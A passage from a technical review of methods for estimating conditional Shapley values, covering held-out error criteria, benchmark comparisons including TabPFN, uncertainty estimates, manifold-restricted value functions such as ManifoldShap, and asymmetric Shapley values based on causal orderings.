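The same happens with any number of features. If the estimate of v(S) is too high, the Shapley values of the features in S rise by the same total amount as those of the other features fall. The sum of all the Shapley values stays the same because, by the efficiency axiom, it depends only on v for the full and the empty coalition, and none of these methods has to estimate a conditional expectation for either.

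Frye and colleagues proposed a more useful check, which compares the estimates with the model's outputs on cases held out from training:

MSE_v = average over coalitions S and held-out cases x of (f(x) − v̂(S, x))²

Here v̂ is the estimated value function. It may seem odd to compare v̂ with the full output, since even a perfect estimate from partial information won't match it. But the same property of squared error splits the score in two:

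MSE_v = average of (v(S, x) − v̂(S, x))² + average of (f(x) − v(S, x))²

The first part is the estimator's error. The second remains even for a perfect estimator, because the known features don't fully determine the output. It is the same for every estimator, so the estimator with the lowest score has the most accurate value function, apart from chance variation in the held-out sample.

In the two-feature example, the perfect conditional function has an average squared error of 36 when only x1 is known and 0 when only x2 is known, so its score is 18. The marginal function has errors of 100 and 0, so its score is 50. The difference of 32 is the marginal function's average squared error as an estimate of the conditional values. With real data, the lowest possible score is usually unknown, so an analyst who saw a score of 18 couldn't tell that the function was perfect.

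The criterion also measures errors in v rather than in the Shapley values, where errors for different coalitions can cancel. Olsen and colleagues computed both kinds of error on simulated data and found very similar rankings.

Sampling methods average a finite number of draws, which inflates their squared error by the conditional variance of the output divided by the number of draws, as *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* points out. With 250 draws, this adds about 0.4% of the floor. That is usually negligible, but some of the leading methods below are only about 1% apart. The paper removes the inflation by splitting the draws into two halves, computing an error from each, and multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one.

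Frye and colleagues used their criterion in 2020 to compare marginal sampling, their autoencoder and their surrogate network:

| Data | Marginal | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | Unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | Unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | Unknown |

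The drug data are the most informative because exact matching gives the minimum score. Subtracting it leaves errors of 0.0198 for marginal sampling, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0005 for the surrogate. The autoencoder therefore removed only about half of the error from marginal sampling, although its raw score looks fairly close to the others. The surrogate also varied less between training runs and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. Its advantage is expected because its training directly minimises the criterion. The autoencoder instead learns the distribution of the features, so an analyst can reuse it for other models trained on the same data.

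### Simulations with known answers

Olsen and colleagues tested a much wider range of conditional estimators than the two Frye and colleagues compared, starting with simulated data for which they could compute the true conditional Shapley values. They generated eight jointly normal features, with a correlation of ρ^|i−j| between features i and j, and set ρ to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, even the first and last features have a correlation of 0.48. They trained each model on 1,000 points and explained its predictions for 250 others. The models ranged from a linear one to sums of cosine curves with products of feature pairs.

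With independent features, marginal sampling was among the most accurate methods, as expected. With correlated features, the Gaussian and copula methods were the most accurate for every model except the plain linear one, for which separate linear regressions did best. When the features are normally distributed, the conditional expectation of a linear model is itself linear, so these regressions had the right form. They did poorly when the model included products of features.

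The autoencoder and the conditional trees generally came second at moderate correlations. At ρ = 0.9, separate projection pursuit regressions were more accurate than both on the more complex models. Projection pursuit regression adds up several smooth functions, each applied to a different weighted sum of the features. Marginal sampling was often the least accurate method at this correlation.

The Gaussian method had an advantage because the features were normally distributed, as it assumes. It became less accurate when the researchers replaced them with skewed, heavy-tailed features. The autoencoder was then the second most accurate, behind a method that assumed the correct skewed distribution. The regressions also had an advantage, because the researchers tuned many of the regression settings but left the sampling methods at their defaults.

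The amount of training data made little difference to the ranking, except that marginal sampling did relatively better with only 100 points. Olsen and colleagues also note that the same cases tend to be difficult for every method and often lie at the edges of the training data. This is unfortunate because people often want explanations for unusual cases.

The 2023 preprint of *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* gives run times for one of the more complex models at ρ = 0.5. The Gaussian method took 37 minutes to explain 250 cases, 35 of them spent running the model. The separate projection pursuit regressions took 1 minute 39 seconds to train and then explained all the cases in half a second. The neural surrogates took 7.5 and 14 hours, mainly because the researchers tried several settings for each. With a linear model, the same number of model runs took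 only about 3 seconds, so the gap between sampling and regression is much smaller when the model is fast.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) repeated the most demanding of these simulations with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes a new table as context and predicts the missing outcomes without further training, so an analyst can run a separate regression for each coalition without training a new model each time.

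TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. It also beat the autoencoder and the conditional trees at ρ = 0.5 and 0.9, but not the Gaussian and copula methods, whose assumptions again matched the data. By default, TabPFN averages eight predictions. Using only one reduced the total time from 210 to 64 seconds with no meaningful loss of accuracy. TabPFN did worse when the model being explained was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps.

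### Results on real data

Both studies used the same real data sets and models, so their held-out errors are comparable. The table gives MSE_v for selected methods, with run times in brackets. The models predict the age of abalone, the progression of diabetes, the quality of red wine, and whether someone in the US census data set Adult earns over $50,000. The TabPFN row is for a version trained further on real tables.

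| Method | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Adult (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 8.679 (1 min) | 0.196 (38 s) | 0.145 (4 h) | 0.041 (1.2 h) |
| Weighted neighbours | 1.540 (4 min) | 0.143 (15 s) | 0.088 (2.6 h) | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 (4 min) | 0.127 (3 min) | 0.118 (4.1 h) | – |
| Copula | 1.223 (15 min) | 0.127 (11 min) | 0.107 (4.9 h) | – |
| Conditional trees | 1.393 (8 min) | 0.158 (7 min) | 0.102 (1 h) | – |
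| Autoencoder | 1.182 (2.6 h) | 0.128 (22 min) | 0.093 (6.2 h) | 0.027 (5.5 days) |
| Separate linear | 1.684 (0.3 s) | 0.126 (2 s) | 0.146 (5 s) | 0.043 (9 h) |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.169 (2 min) | 0.126 (5 min) | 0.129 (25 min) | 0.032 (14.5 days) |
| Separate random forest | 1.239 (1.2 h) | 0.143 (1 h) | 0.071 (9.4 h) | 0.027 (99 days) |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.190 (6 min) | 0.135 (19 min) | 0.082 (1.7 h) | 0.026 (35 days) |
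| Olsen's neural surrogate | 1.169 (3.9 days) | 0.135 (1.5 h) | 0.130 (24 h) | 0.045 (3.5 days) |
| Separate TabPFN | 1.136 (2 min) | 0.125 (14 min) | 0.129 (29 min) | 0.029 (3 days) |

The times for TabPFN are elapsed times on a GPU and the others are CPU times, so they are only roughly comparable. The earlier study also ran the Adult dataset on a different computer from the other datasets.

The abalone measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, and for them the choice between marginal and conditional sampling matters far more than the choice of conditional method. TabPFN scores 1.136, so the floor can't be much higher than that, and more than 7.5 of the marginal score of 8.679 must be error. Both studies also explained an abalone model with sex as an eighth feature. On that model, TabPFN scored 1.142 in 4 minutes, about 3% better than the autoencoder, which took nearly 12 hours.

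The diabetes results show that a simple method can work well when its form suits the model and the data. The model is linear, because it is a regression on weighted sums of the features, and most of the features are roughly normal. Separate linear regressions took 2 seconds and came within 0.001 of the best score.

The wine model is a random forest, and separate random forests explained it best by a wide margin. TabPFN's score of 0.129 is nearly double their 0.071 (lower is better), so Olsen and Christensen understate the difference on this data when they describe TabPFN as only slightly worse than tree-based methods for models that aren't smooth. The other TabPFN versions they tested scored between 0.142 and 0.145, about the same as marginal sampling.

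Their description fits Adult better, where the model is a set of boosted trees. TabPFN scored 0.029 there, against 0.026 for separate boosted trees. A version of TabPFN that made one prediction instead of eight reached the same 0.029 in 11 hours. However, much of the random forests' long run time came from tuning. Olsen and colleagues also fitted smaller forests with default settings, which scored 0.028 after 13 hours of training.

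TabPFN was less successful as a surrogate. When Olsen and Christensen marked whole columns as missing, one version scored 6.5 on the seven-feature abalone data. The best score fell to 1.16 when they included rows with missing columns in the context and ran the network separately for each coalition size. They suspect that TabPFN's artificial training tables rarely had entire columns missing.

### Choosing an estimator

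Olsen and colleagues recommend choosing an estimation method based on the type, distribution and number of features and the form of the model. The table combines their advice with the TabPFN results.

| Situation | Methods to try first |
|---|---|
| Features almost independent | Marginal sampling |
| Numerical features, close to normal | Gaussian |
| Numerical features, skewed | Copula, autoencoder |
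| Categorical features only, with few levels | Counting how often each combination occurs |
| Numerical and categorical features | Conditional trees, autoencoder, separate regressions |
| Smooth model | Separate projection pursuit regressions, TabPFN |
| Tree-based model | Separate random forests or boosted trees |
| Too many features for separate regressions | Autoencoder, surrogate model |

The number of features limits the choice most. On the Adult data, the full table for the surrogate model would have had 491 million rows, and the computer ran out of memory. When there are many features, analysts can sample coalitions at random, or group related features and explain each group as a single feature.

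The best method also depends on how the explanations will be used. A bank that has to explain each decision immediately would do better with regressions, which it can train in advance alongside the model. A researcher comparing several models on the same data can fit one sampling method and reuse its draws for all of them.

Since no method was the most accurate on every data set, it makes sense to try two or three and compare their held-out errors. The shapr package makes this fairly easy because it includes all the sampling methods described above and both kinds of regression, and it reports MSE_v with each set of explanations. Its regressions can use any model from the R package parsnip, and a companion package, shaprpy, provides the same methods in Python.

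### Uncertainty of the estimates

Estimated Shapley values have several sources of error, and the standard deviations that software reports usually cover only some of them. One source is the sampling of coalitions. The shapr package computes Shapley values by weighted least squares, choosing them so that, across coalitions S, the average output plus the Shapley values of the features in S is as close as possible to v(S). Using a random sample of coalitions instead of all 2^n makes the solution approximate rather than exact.

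Jullum and colleagues describe two ways to make the approximation more accurate, which are to include the complement of every sampled coalition and to correct the weights for the chance that a coalition enters the sample at all. In experiments by two of the package's developers, combining them matched the accuracy of the standard method with 5% to 50% as many coalitions.

shapr uses a bootstrap to decide when to stop sampling, repeatedly resampling the coalitions it has already used and measuring how much the Shapley values change. For each case, it divides the largest standard deviation by the range between the highest and lowest Shapley values, and it stops when the median of this ratio is small enough. Jullum and colleagues cite a suggested limit of 0.01. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes two bootstrap methods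 for this purpose when coalitions are sampled without repeats.

The standard deviations in shapr's output cover only the error from sampling coalitions, not the error from estimating the conditional distributions, which is often more important. For example, marginal sampling with all 128 coalitions on the abalone data would have no coalition-sampling error, but its estimates of v would be far from the conditional ones. Comparing the results of two quite different estimators gives a better idea of the estimation error, although both could be wrong in the same direction.

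*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* bases its population-level confidence intervals on the average squared error that remains when only the features in S are known, E[(f(X) − v(S, X))²], which is the lowest achievable with that coalition. A feature's importance is the Shapley-weighted average reduction in this error when the feature joins a coalition. The importances add up to the variance of the model's predictions.

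The estimator fits a copula to part of the data and measures the reductions on the rest, then swaps the parts until it has measured the reduction for every case. The importance is the average reduction over all cases, and its standard error is calculated from how much the reductions vary between cases. Intervals for a single case would be harder to obtain, because only the data near that case are directly relevant.

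With 500 observations and independent normal features, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of simulated data sets. They were less reliable when two of the features were correlated:

| Correlation | Coverage for the first feature | Coverage for the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

The low coverage at 0.9 does not improve with more data. The estimates approach the true values, but the standard errors remain too small. Assuming the wrong copula also reduces coverage. When two features tended to take very low values together and the estimator assumed a Gaussian copula, coverage fell to 80% and 88%.

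For correlations of about 0.9 or more, the paper recommends computing the standard errors with a bootstrap or reporting a single importance for the group of correlated features. That threshold looks too high, because coverage for the second feature was only 78% at a correlation of 0.6, and in another of the paper's simulations it was 77% and 70% at 0.8. Each figure comes from just 60 simulated data sets, but these results are too far below 95% to be chance. Grouping is therefore worth considering at lower correlations too. For single predictions, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* similarly suggests adding up the Shapley values within each group of dependent features. Errors that only move credit between features in the same group then don't affect the group's total.

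## Keeping interventions within realistic inputs

Several researchers have proposed compromises between marginal and conditional values. Their value functions set the known features directly, as the marginal method does, but reduce or remove the influence of unrealistic inputs.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, calculate how much those inputs can matter. Suppose two models agree throughout some region, and all their outputs lie between −B and B. If a share Q of the filled-in points for a coalition lies in the region, the models' values of v for that coalition differ by at most

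2B × (1 − Q)

For example, if outputs range from −1 to 1 and 10% of the points lie outside the region, the difference is at most 0.2. If the region contains every realistic input, Q is 1 for conditional draws, so the two models have identical conditional values. Q can be much lower for marginal draws. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that if all the data lie on a diagonal line, changing a model's outputs off the line can produce any marginal values.

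### Multiplying the model by the data density

Joint Baseline Shapley, which Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, replaces the missing features with those of a fixed baseline x′, such as the mean, and multiplies the model's output by the data density p at the resulting point:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) × p(x_S, x′_R)

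An unrealistic combination has a density close to zero, so the model's output there hardly counts. A random version averages over many baselines.

The method is meant to satisfy a condition called strong T-robustness. Take any two models f1 and f2 for which

|f1(x) − f2(x)| × p(x) ≤ ε for every x

The condition requires the two models' values of v to differ by at most T × ε for every coalition, where T is a constant. With ε = 0.01, the models can differ by 1 where the density is 0.01, and by 100 where it is 0.0001. Joint Baseline Shapley satisfies the condition with T = 1, because the difference in v is the difference between the models at a single point times the density there. Yeh and colleagues prove that no other value function satisfies both this condition and their versions of the usual axioms, which apply to the density as well as the model.

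They also show that conditional values fail the condition, which seems to contradict Lin and colleagues. The two results differ in how they treat rare cases. Strong T-robustness allows two models to make very different predictions for a rare case. With all features known, the conditional v is the prediction f(x), so v can differ just as much. The guarantee for conditional values applies only if the models agree on all realistic inputs, including rare ones.

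Joint Baseline Shapley passes because it explains the prediction multiplied by the input's probability density, rather than the prediction alone. Its values add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), so they also reflect how common the case is. In the two-feature example, f = 10 × x2 and the correlation is 0.8. With the baseline (0, 0) and the case (1, 2), changing x1 from 0 to 1 while x2 stays at 2 leaves the output at 20 but makes the point 21 times as dense, because a high x2 is more plausible alongside a high x1. x1 therefore gets 48% of the total credit, compared with 20% under conditional Shapley, although the model doesn't use it.

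Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give a more extreme counterexample. The two features are independent and standard normal, and the model is f = exp(x1²/2), which uses only x1. Multiplying by the density gives

f(x) × p(x) = exp(x1²/2) × (1/2π) × exp(−x1²/2) × exp(−x2²/2) = (1/2π) × exp(−x2²/2)

The density cancels x1, so the only feature the model uses gets zero for every case and x2 gets all the credit. The example is artificial, and the average of f is infinite, so the marginal values exist only as estimates from a finite sample. But the cancellation doesn't depend on that average, and partial cancellation could occur whenever a model's output rises towards the edges of the data.

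Yeh and colleagues tested their Joint Baseline values by comparing a model of income with a version they had altered almost entirely on inputs outside the data. The alteration made the credit for sex negative when they filled in missing features from baselines, and reduced it by more than half with conditional values. Joint Baseline values changed only slightly. However, for one of the two conditional estimates, they altered the surrogate model used to estimate v instead of the income model, which is a different kind of manipulation.

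They also ranked the pixels of 50 images by Shapley value and removed the highest-ranked first. The Joint Baseline ranking reduced f × p fastest, but the ordinary baseline ranking reduced the prediction f fastest. This result follows from the definition and makes Joint Baseline a poor choice for explaining the prediction.

### Discarding unrealistic points

ManifoldShap, the alternative that Taufiq and colleagues propose, uses the density only to decide which points to keep. The analyst chooses a region Z of realistic inputs, and the value function is the interventional expectation restricted to it:

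v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

This definition works with either meaning of "interventional". If the intervention is on the program's inputs, as in most of the paper's experiments, the missing features come from random rows of the data, and ManifoldShap is the marginal method without the spliced points that lie outside Z. With a classifier g that returns 1 inside Z and 0 outside, the estimate is a ratio:

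v(S) ≈ (average of f × g) / (average of g)

Both averages use the same spliced points. Suppose four points have outputs of 10, 12, 14 and 100, and the last is outside Z. The marginal estimate is 34, and the ManifoldShap estimate is 9 / 0.75 = 12, the average of the first three.

The denominator is the share of spliced points that are realistic. When this share is low, marginal values would depend heavily on unrealistic inputs. The ManifoldShap estimate also uses few of the draws, so the analyst needs more of them.

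If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values of v differ by at most δ, because v is an average over points in Z. A Shapley value averages differences between two values of v, so it can change by at most 2δ, however much the models differ outside Z. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that no other way of drawing the missing features that has this robustness guarantee stays closer to the interventional distribution. Conditional values lack the guarantee if Z leaves out any real cases, because even when no features are known, v is the average output over all cases, including those outside Z.

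Restricting the points has a side effect, which the two-feature example shows. Let Z be the smallest region that contains 99% of the cases. With x1 = 1 known, only values of x2 between −0.92 and 2.52 remain inside Z. The marginal draws in that range have an average of 0.30, so v(x1 known) is 3, compared with 0 in the marginal calculation and 8 in the conditional one. The Shapley values depend on the size of the region:

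| Method | Value for x1 | Value for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 20 |
| ManifoldShap, Z with 99.9% of cases | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| ManifoldShap, Z with 99% of cases | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| ManifoldShap, Z with 95% of cases | 2.2 | 17.8 |
| Conditional | 4 | 16 |

The unused feature gets credit because the region is slanted, so knowing x1 limits which values of x2 are allowed. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero if Z is a box, with separate limits for each feature, but the realistic region for correlated features is rarely a box. They argue that some credit is reasonable anyway, using a weaker form of the argument for conditional values. Inside Z, nobody could distinguish the model from one that also uses x1 to check whether a point is in Z.

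### Tests on altered and unaltered models

The main synthetic test uses two normal features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returns x1. Taufiq and colleagues explained 500 points and counted how often the unused feature, x2, ranked first. It never did with interventional values, but it did for 4% of points with ManifoldShap, about 20% with the random version of Joint Baseline Shapley, and over 30% with conditional values.

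The conditional result follows from the definition of conditional Shapley values. By the formula for linear models, x2 ranks first whenever x1 lies between 0 and 0.85 × x2, which holds for 32% of points. That share would approach 50% as the correlation approached 1.

The researchers then changed the model outside a region containing 99.9% of the data, so that its output there also depended on x2. Its test error was still zero, but interventional values now ranked x2 first for more than half of the points. ManifoldShap ranked x2 first for about 10%, fewer than any other method. ManifoldShap ignores everything outside Z, so a perfectly matched region would have kept the figure at 4%. The increase probably comes from errors in estimating the region.

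They also tested models on COMPAS, a data set of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and on Communities and Crime, which covers communities across the United States. The models relied on race for realistic inputs but behaved differently elsewhere. With marginal, conditional and random Joint Baseline values, columns that had no influence on realistic predictions ranked first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked those columns first. The conditional values failed because those columns were correlated with race, while the marginal values failed for a different reason.

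These results are encouraging for auditors, but the tests favoured ManifoldShap in two ways. On the real data, the researchers used the same region to alter the models and to explain them, whereas an auditor would have to guess where a model's behaviour changes. They also measured accuracy against the unaltered model's interventional values. This standard favours interventional values on unaltered models, as did the standard in Janzing and colleagues' tests. Applying it to the altered models assumes that behaviour off the data doesn't matter, which an engineer responsible for the program might dispute. The tests therefore show that ManifoldShap stays close to its intended target without establishing that the target is right.

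### Choosing the region

The analyst can define Z as all points with a density above some threshold, but a sensible threshold varies widely between data sets. It is easier to choose a share of the data, such as 99%, and set the threshold so that this share of held-out cases has a density above it. If the density used is the true one, this gives the smallest region that contains the chosen share.

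The density has to be estimated. Kernel density estimation places a small bump at each data point and adds them up. It works well with few features, but its squared error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)) for n rows and d features. Halving this error takes about three times as many rows with 2 features, but over 11,000 times as many with 50. Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder for larger problems. Another option is a classifier trained to distinguish real rows from rows with randomly altered features.

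ManifoldShap can work with a fairly poor density estimate because it uses the estimate only to decide whether a point is within the realistic region. In a test with 50 features, all with pairwise correlations of 0.9, it ranked the correct feature first for 80% of points with the crudest density estimate and 81% with the true density. The random version of Joint Baseline Shapley did so for 17.5% with the crudest estimate and 13% with the true density, so its errors came from its definition rather than the density estimate. With 100 to 500 features, ManifoldShap still ranked the correct feature first for over 80% of points, while marginal values ranked the wrong one first for over 90%.

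The size of the region matters more. A larger Z keeps the values closer to the interventional ones and excludes fewer informative comparisons, but gives less protection against strange behaviour at the edges of the data. In a test where one feature followed a sine curve of the other, ManifoldShap stayed closer to the interventional answer than conditional values did when Z held at least 85% of the data. At 80%, the values for the unused feature were no longer centred on zero. ManifoldShap differs least from conditional values when features are nearly identical, which is also when marginal values are least trustworthy. When two features had a correlation of 0.99, even a region with 99% of the data gave almost the same results as conditional values.

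ManifoldShap is also limited because Z has to contain the case being explained. In Frye and colleagues' outlier test, the outliers made up 1% of the data, so a region holding 99% could exclude all of them, and ManifoldShap would be undefined for the cases that most needed an explanation. It makes sense to compute the Shapley values for two or three sizes of Z and report how much the values change.

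### Other ways to stay near the data

*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) describes cohort Shapley, which avoids artificial inputs. Its v(S) is the average prediction for real cases that are similar to the one under study in all the known features. The analyst has to decide what counts as similar, for example incomes within 5,000 of each other. If the analyst sorts every feature into bins, the results are conditional Shapley values for the binned data, so features the model doesn't use can get credit too.

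Neighbourhood SHAP, from *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021), gives more weight to reference cases near the one being explained. This makes the spliced points more realistic and the results harder to manipulate. With a narrow neighbourhood, however, the values explain why a prediction differs from those for similar cases rather than from the average prediction. In one of the paper's examples, temperature had a positive marginal value but a negative value within a small neighbourhood.

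Researchers have since applied the idea beyond Shapley values. Vu et al. (2025) introduce *EMaP*, which alters inputs by moving them at right angles to the data manifold, and show that this better preserves the overall shape of the data. *EMaP* improved several explanation methods that rely on altered inputs and helped them resist a recent attack.

Readers of explanations may not notice unrealistic inputs. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study with fraud analysts, one variant drew each missing feature separately. This breaks even the correlations among the missing features and produces more impossible combinations than the usual marginal method, but the analysts rated its explanations the clearest.

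## Restricting the orderings: asymmetric Shapley values

The methods so far change the value function v and give every ordering of the features equal weight. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, keep the conditional value function and change the weights w(π) in the ordering form of the formula. The weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Asymmetric Shapley values satisfy all of the four axioms except symmetry.

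Under conditional values, the symmetry axiom applies to two features that carry the same information about the output, whatever else is known. This usually means that each feature determines the other. Frye and colleagues argue that if one causes the other, an analyst may want to give the cause all the credit, which symmetry forbids. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) raises a similar objection for payments on a joint project, where anyone who copies a colleague's work can take part of the colleague's pay. Placing the original before the copy in every ordering prevents this, because the copy then adds nothing.

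Game theorists had dropped symmetry long before asymmetric Shapley values were introduced. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, examines how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the possible solutions. Monderer and Samet (2002), in *Variations on the shapley value*, survey the solutions that pay each player a weighted average of what that player adds to coalitions. They call the efficient ones quasivalues, and the Shapley value is the only quasivalue that is also symmetric. *Value theory without symmetry* (2000) equates quasivalues with random-order values, which are averages over randomly drawn orderings.

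Frye and colleagues cite this theory to claim that only asymmetric Shapley values satisfy the three remaining axioms. Strictly, the claim also requires that a player who never lowers the value of any coalition cannot receive a negative share. Without this condition, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on the two orderings of two players would also satisfy the axioms.

Restricting the orderings to a hierarchy also predates asymmetric Shapley values. In 1992, Faigle and Kern published a version of the Shapley value in which some players can join only after others, and *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) uses it. Frye and colleagues' contribution was to base the hierarchy on cause and effect.

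### Causes first or effects first

Frye and colleagues describe two ways to choose the weights. The distal approach gives equal weight to every ordering in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to the rest. The proximate approach does the same for orderings in which effects come before their causes. The analyst doesn't need a complete causal graph. If they know only that age comes before everything else, they can put age first and leave the other features in any order. With no causal knowledge, both approaches give ordinary Shapley values.

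In the two-feature example, with f = 10 × x2, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the conditional value function is 0 with nothing known, 8 with x1 known, and 20 with x2 or both known. The results depend on which ordering counts:

| Orderings | Value for x1 | Value for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with equal weight | (8 + 0)/2 = 4 | (12 + 20)/2 = 16 |
| Only x1 first | 8 − 0 = 8 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Only x2 first | 20 − 20 = 0 | 20 − 0 = 20 |

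Suppose x1 causes x2. The distal values are then 8 for x1 and 12 for x2. Learning only that x1 = 1 moves the expected prediction by 8. It also leads us to expect x2 = 0.8, so x2 gets credit only for exceeding that by 1.2. The proximate values are 0 for x1 and 20 for x2, because x1 adds nothing once x2 is known. The proximate approach suits questions about whether a cause influences the prediction other than through its known effect, such as whether gender affects college admissions after allowing for the choice of department.

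van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, show that in a linear model with one cause and one effect, the cause's distal value equals its total effect in a standard mediation analysis. The total effect has a direct part, from the cause's own input to the model, and an indirect part that passes through the other feature. In the example, the direct part is 0 and the indirect part is 8.

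This reading is correct only if x1 causes x2. If a hidden common cause produces the whole correlation, neither feature comes before the other, so the analyst has to use both orderings and gets 4 and 16 again. Heskes and colleagues object that x1 then gets credit even though changing it would have no effect on x2. Restricting the orderings can't fix this, because the credit comes from the conditional value function.

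*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that the distal approach also gives inconsistent results when the outcome causes the features. For example, an infection might cause inflammation, which in turn causes fever. If a model predicts the infection from both symptoms, inflammation has to come first in the ordering, and fever then adds nothing and gets no credit. If the chain runs the other way, so that one feature affects the outcome only through a second, the first feature comes first and gets credit for all the information it gives about the outcome. In both chains, one feature is connected to the outcome only through the other, but it gets credit in just one. This matters for medical diagnosis, where the features are often symptoms of the condition that the model predicts.

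### When the order makes no difference

Frye and colleagues use conditional values because they think an explanation has to get the correlations right before it can include causes. van de Wiel and colleagues state in a supplement that with marginal values, the symmetric and asymmetric versions are identical. This is true if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions of each feature:

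f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + … + g_n(x_n)

In the marginal calculation, learning feature i replaces the average of g_i with its actual value and leaves the other terms alone. Therefore

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = g_i(x_i) − E[g_i(X_i)]

The right-hand side doesn't depend on S, so a feature adds the same amount wherever it comes in the ordering. This holds even if the features are correlated, as in the two-feature example.

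The claim fails for models with interactions. Take f = x1 × x2, with two independent features that each have a mean of 0, and a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. The value function is 0 until both features are known, and then 2, so whichever feature comes second gets the whole 2. The marginal values are therefore 1 and 1 if the two orderings have equal weights, but 0 and 2 if x1 always comes first.

Marginal values are the same under every ordering, for every case, only if the model is additive. A restriction that only puts one group of features before another generally changes the values if features in different groups interact, but not if all interactions are within groups. A logistic regression is additive in log odds but not in probabilities, so restricting the order can change an explanation of the probability without changing an explanation of the log odds.

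The formulas in van de Wiel and colleagues' supplement are for linear models, and their claim is correct for those models. The claim would not hold in general for the random forest in their main analysis, but they explain that model with conditional values.

### Census incomes and brain recordings

Frye and colleagues tested the distal approach on US census data. They trained a neural network to predict from 12 features whether someone earns over $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight, which include education, marital status, relationship and occupation. They allowed any order within each group, which left 4! × 8! = 967,680 orderings, or one in 495 of all possible orderings.

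The researchers calculated global values, as in their abalone experiment. Marital status had a larger marginal value than relationship, but the two had equal conditional values because they are tightly correlated. Sex had a fairly small conditional value, but when the orderings were restricted to put the four causes first, it had the largest value of any feature, about 3 percentage points of accuracy.

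Three points is more than it may seem, because the 12 features have limited credit to share. Accuracy here means the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Since 76% of people earn $50,000 or less, guessing at random in those proportions would already be right about 64% of the time.

All three calculations used the same network, so its use of sex as an input did not change. Sex gained credit because it helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses. Some of these associations may not be causal. For example, a relationship value of "husband" reveals a person's sex by definition. The researchers estimated the conditional distributions with their autoencoder, which was less accurate than their surrogate network on census data, so small differences between features may not mean much.

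Moving causes to the front of the ordering can reduce their credit. In the model f = x1 × x2, putting x1 first reduces its value from 1 to 0. A feature gains from going first if it shares information with later features, and loses if it is useful only in combination with them. Frye and colleagues say that causes moved to the front get at least as much credit as before, which may be true of the census network but isn't true in general.

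Their second experiment used one-second recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 time steps. A recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences, predicted whether the patient was having an epileptic seizure. Since most seizures last at least 30 seconds, a seizure normally filled the whole recording. The researchers allowed only the ordering that follows time, so each step got credit for what it added to the steps before it. The credit fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, whereas ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording.

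The comparison overstates the effect of the ordering, because the ordinary values were marginal and the asymmetric ones conditional. The experiment does show that a short stretch of signal is nearly enough for the prediction, which helps someone designing a seizure alarm decide how much signal the device needs. It doesn't show that the first 25 steps are special. Each recording is an arbitrary piece of a continuous signal, so reversing the order would probably move most of the credit to the end.

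### Predicting accuracy without retraining

The brain recordings also illustrate a practical use of asymmetric values, which is to predict how well a model would do with fewer features. Suppose all the features in group U come before those in group V, and write A(S) for the network's accuracy when only the features in S are known. Along every allowed ordering, the contributions add up to

total for U = A(U) − A(nothing)

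total for V = A(everything) − A(U)

The second total is the accuracy the model would lose without V. Placing a single feature last therefore estimates whether the model could perform as well without it, which ordinary Shapley values measure poorly.

Frye and colleagues checked this by training a separate classifier for each time step, using only the signal up to that point. The classifiers' accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values. An analyst could therefore have used a single model to find how many steps were needed.

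The two approaches agree only if the models are flexible enough. In a simulation by van de Wiel and colleagues, a gene affected the severity of a disease, and the outcome depended on the square of that severity. Their model used a flexible curve for severity and a straight line for the gene. When they refitted it without severity, the straight line could not reproduce the gene's curved effect through severity. The conditional calculation did reproduce it, because it kept the original model and averaged over the missing severity.

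### A causal link of zero strength

The main objection to asymmetric values comes from Heskes and colleagues, who show that they can jump when an analyst adds a causal link that has no effect. Their example is XOR, a function of two binary features that is 1 if the features differ and 0 if they are equal. The features are independent and each is 1 half the time. For a case with an output of 1, the value function is:

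- v(nothing known) = ½
- v(x1 known) = v(x2 known) = ½, because one feature alone says nothing about whether the two differ
- v(both known) = 1

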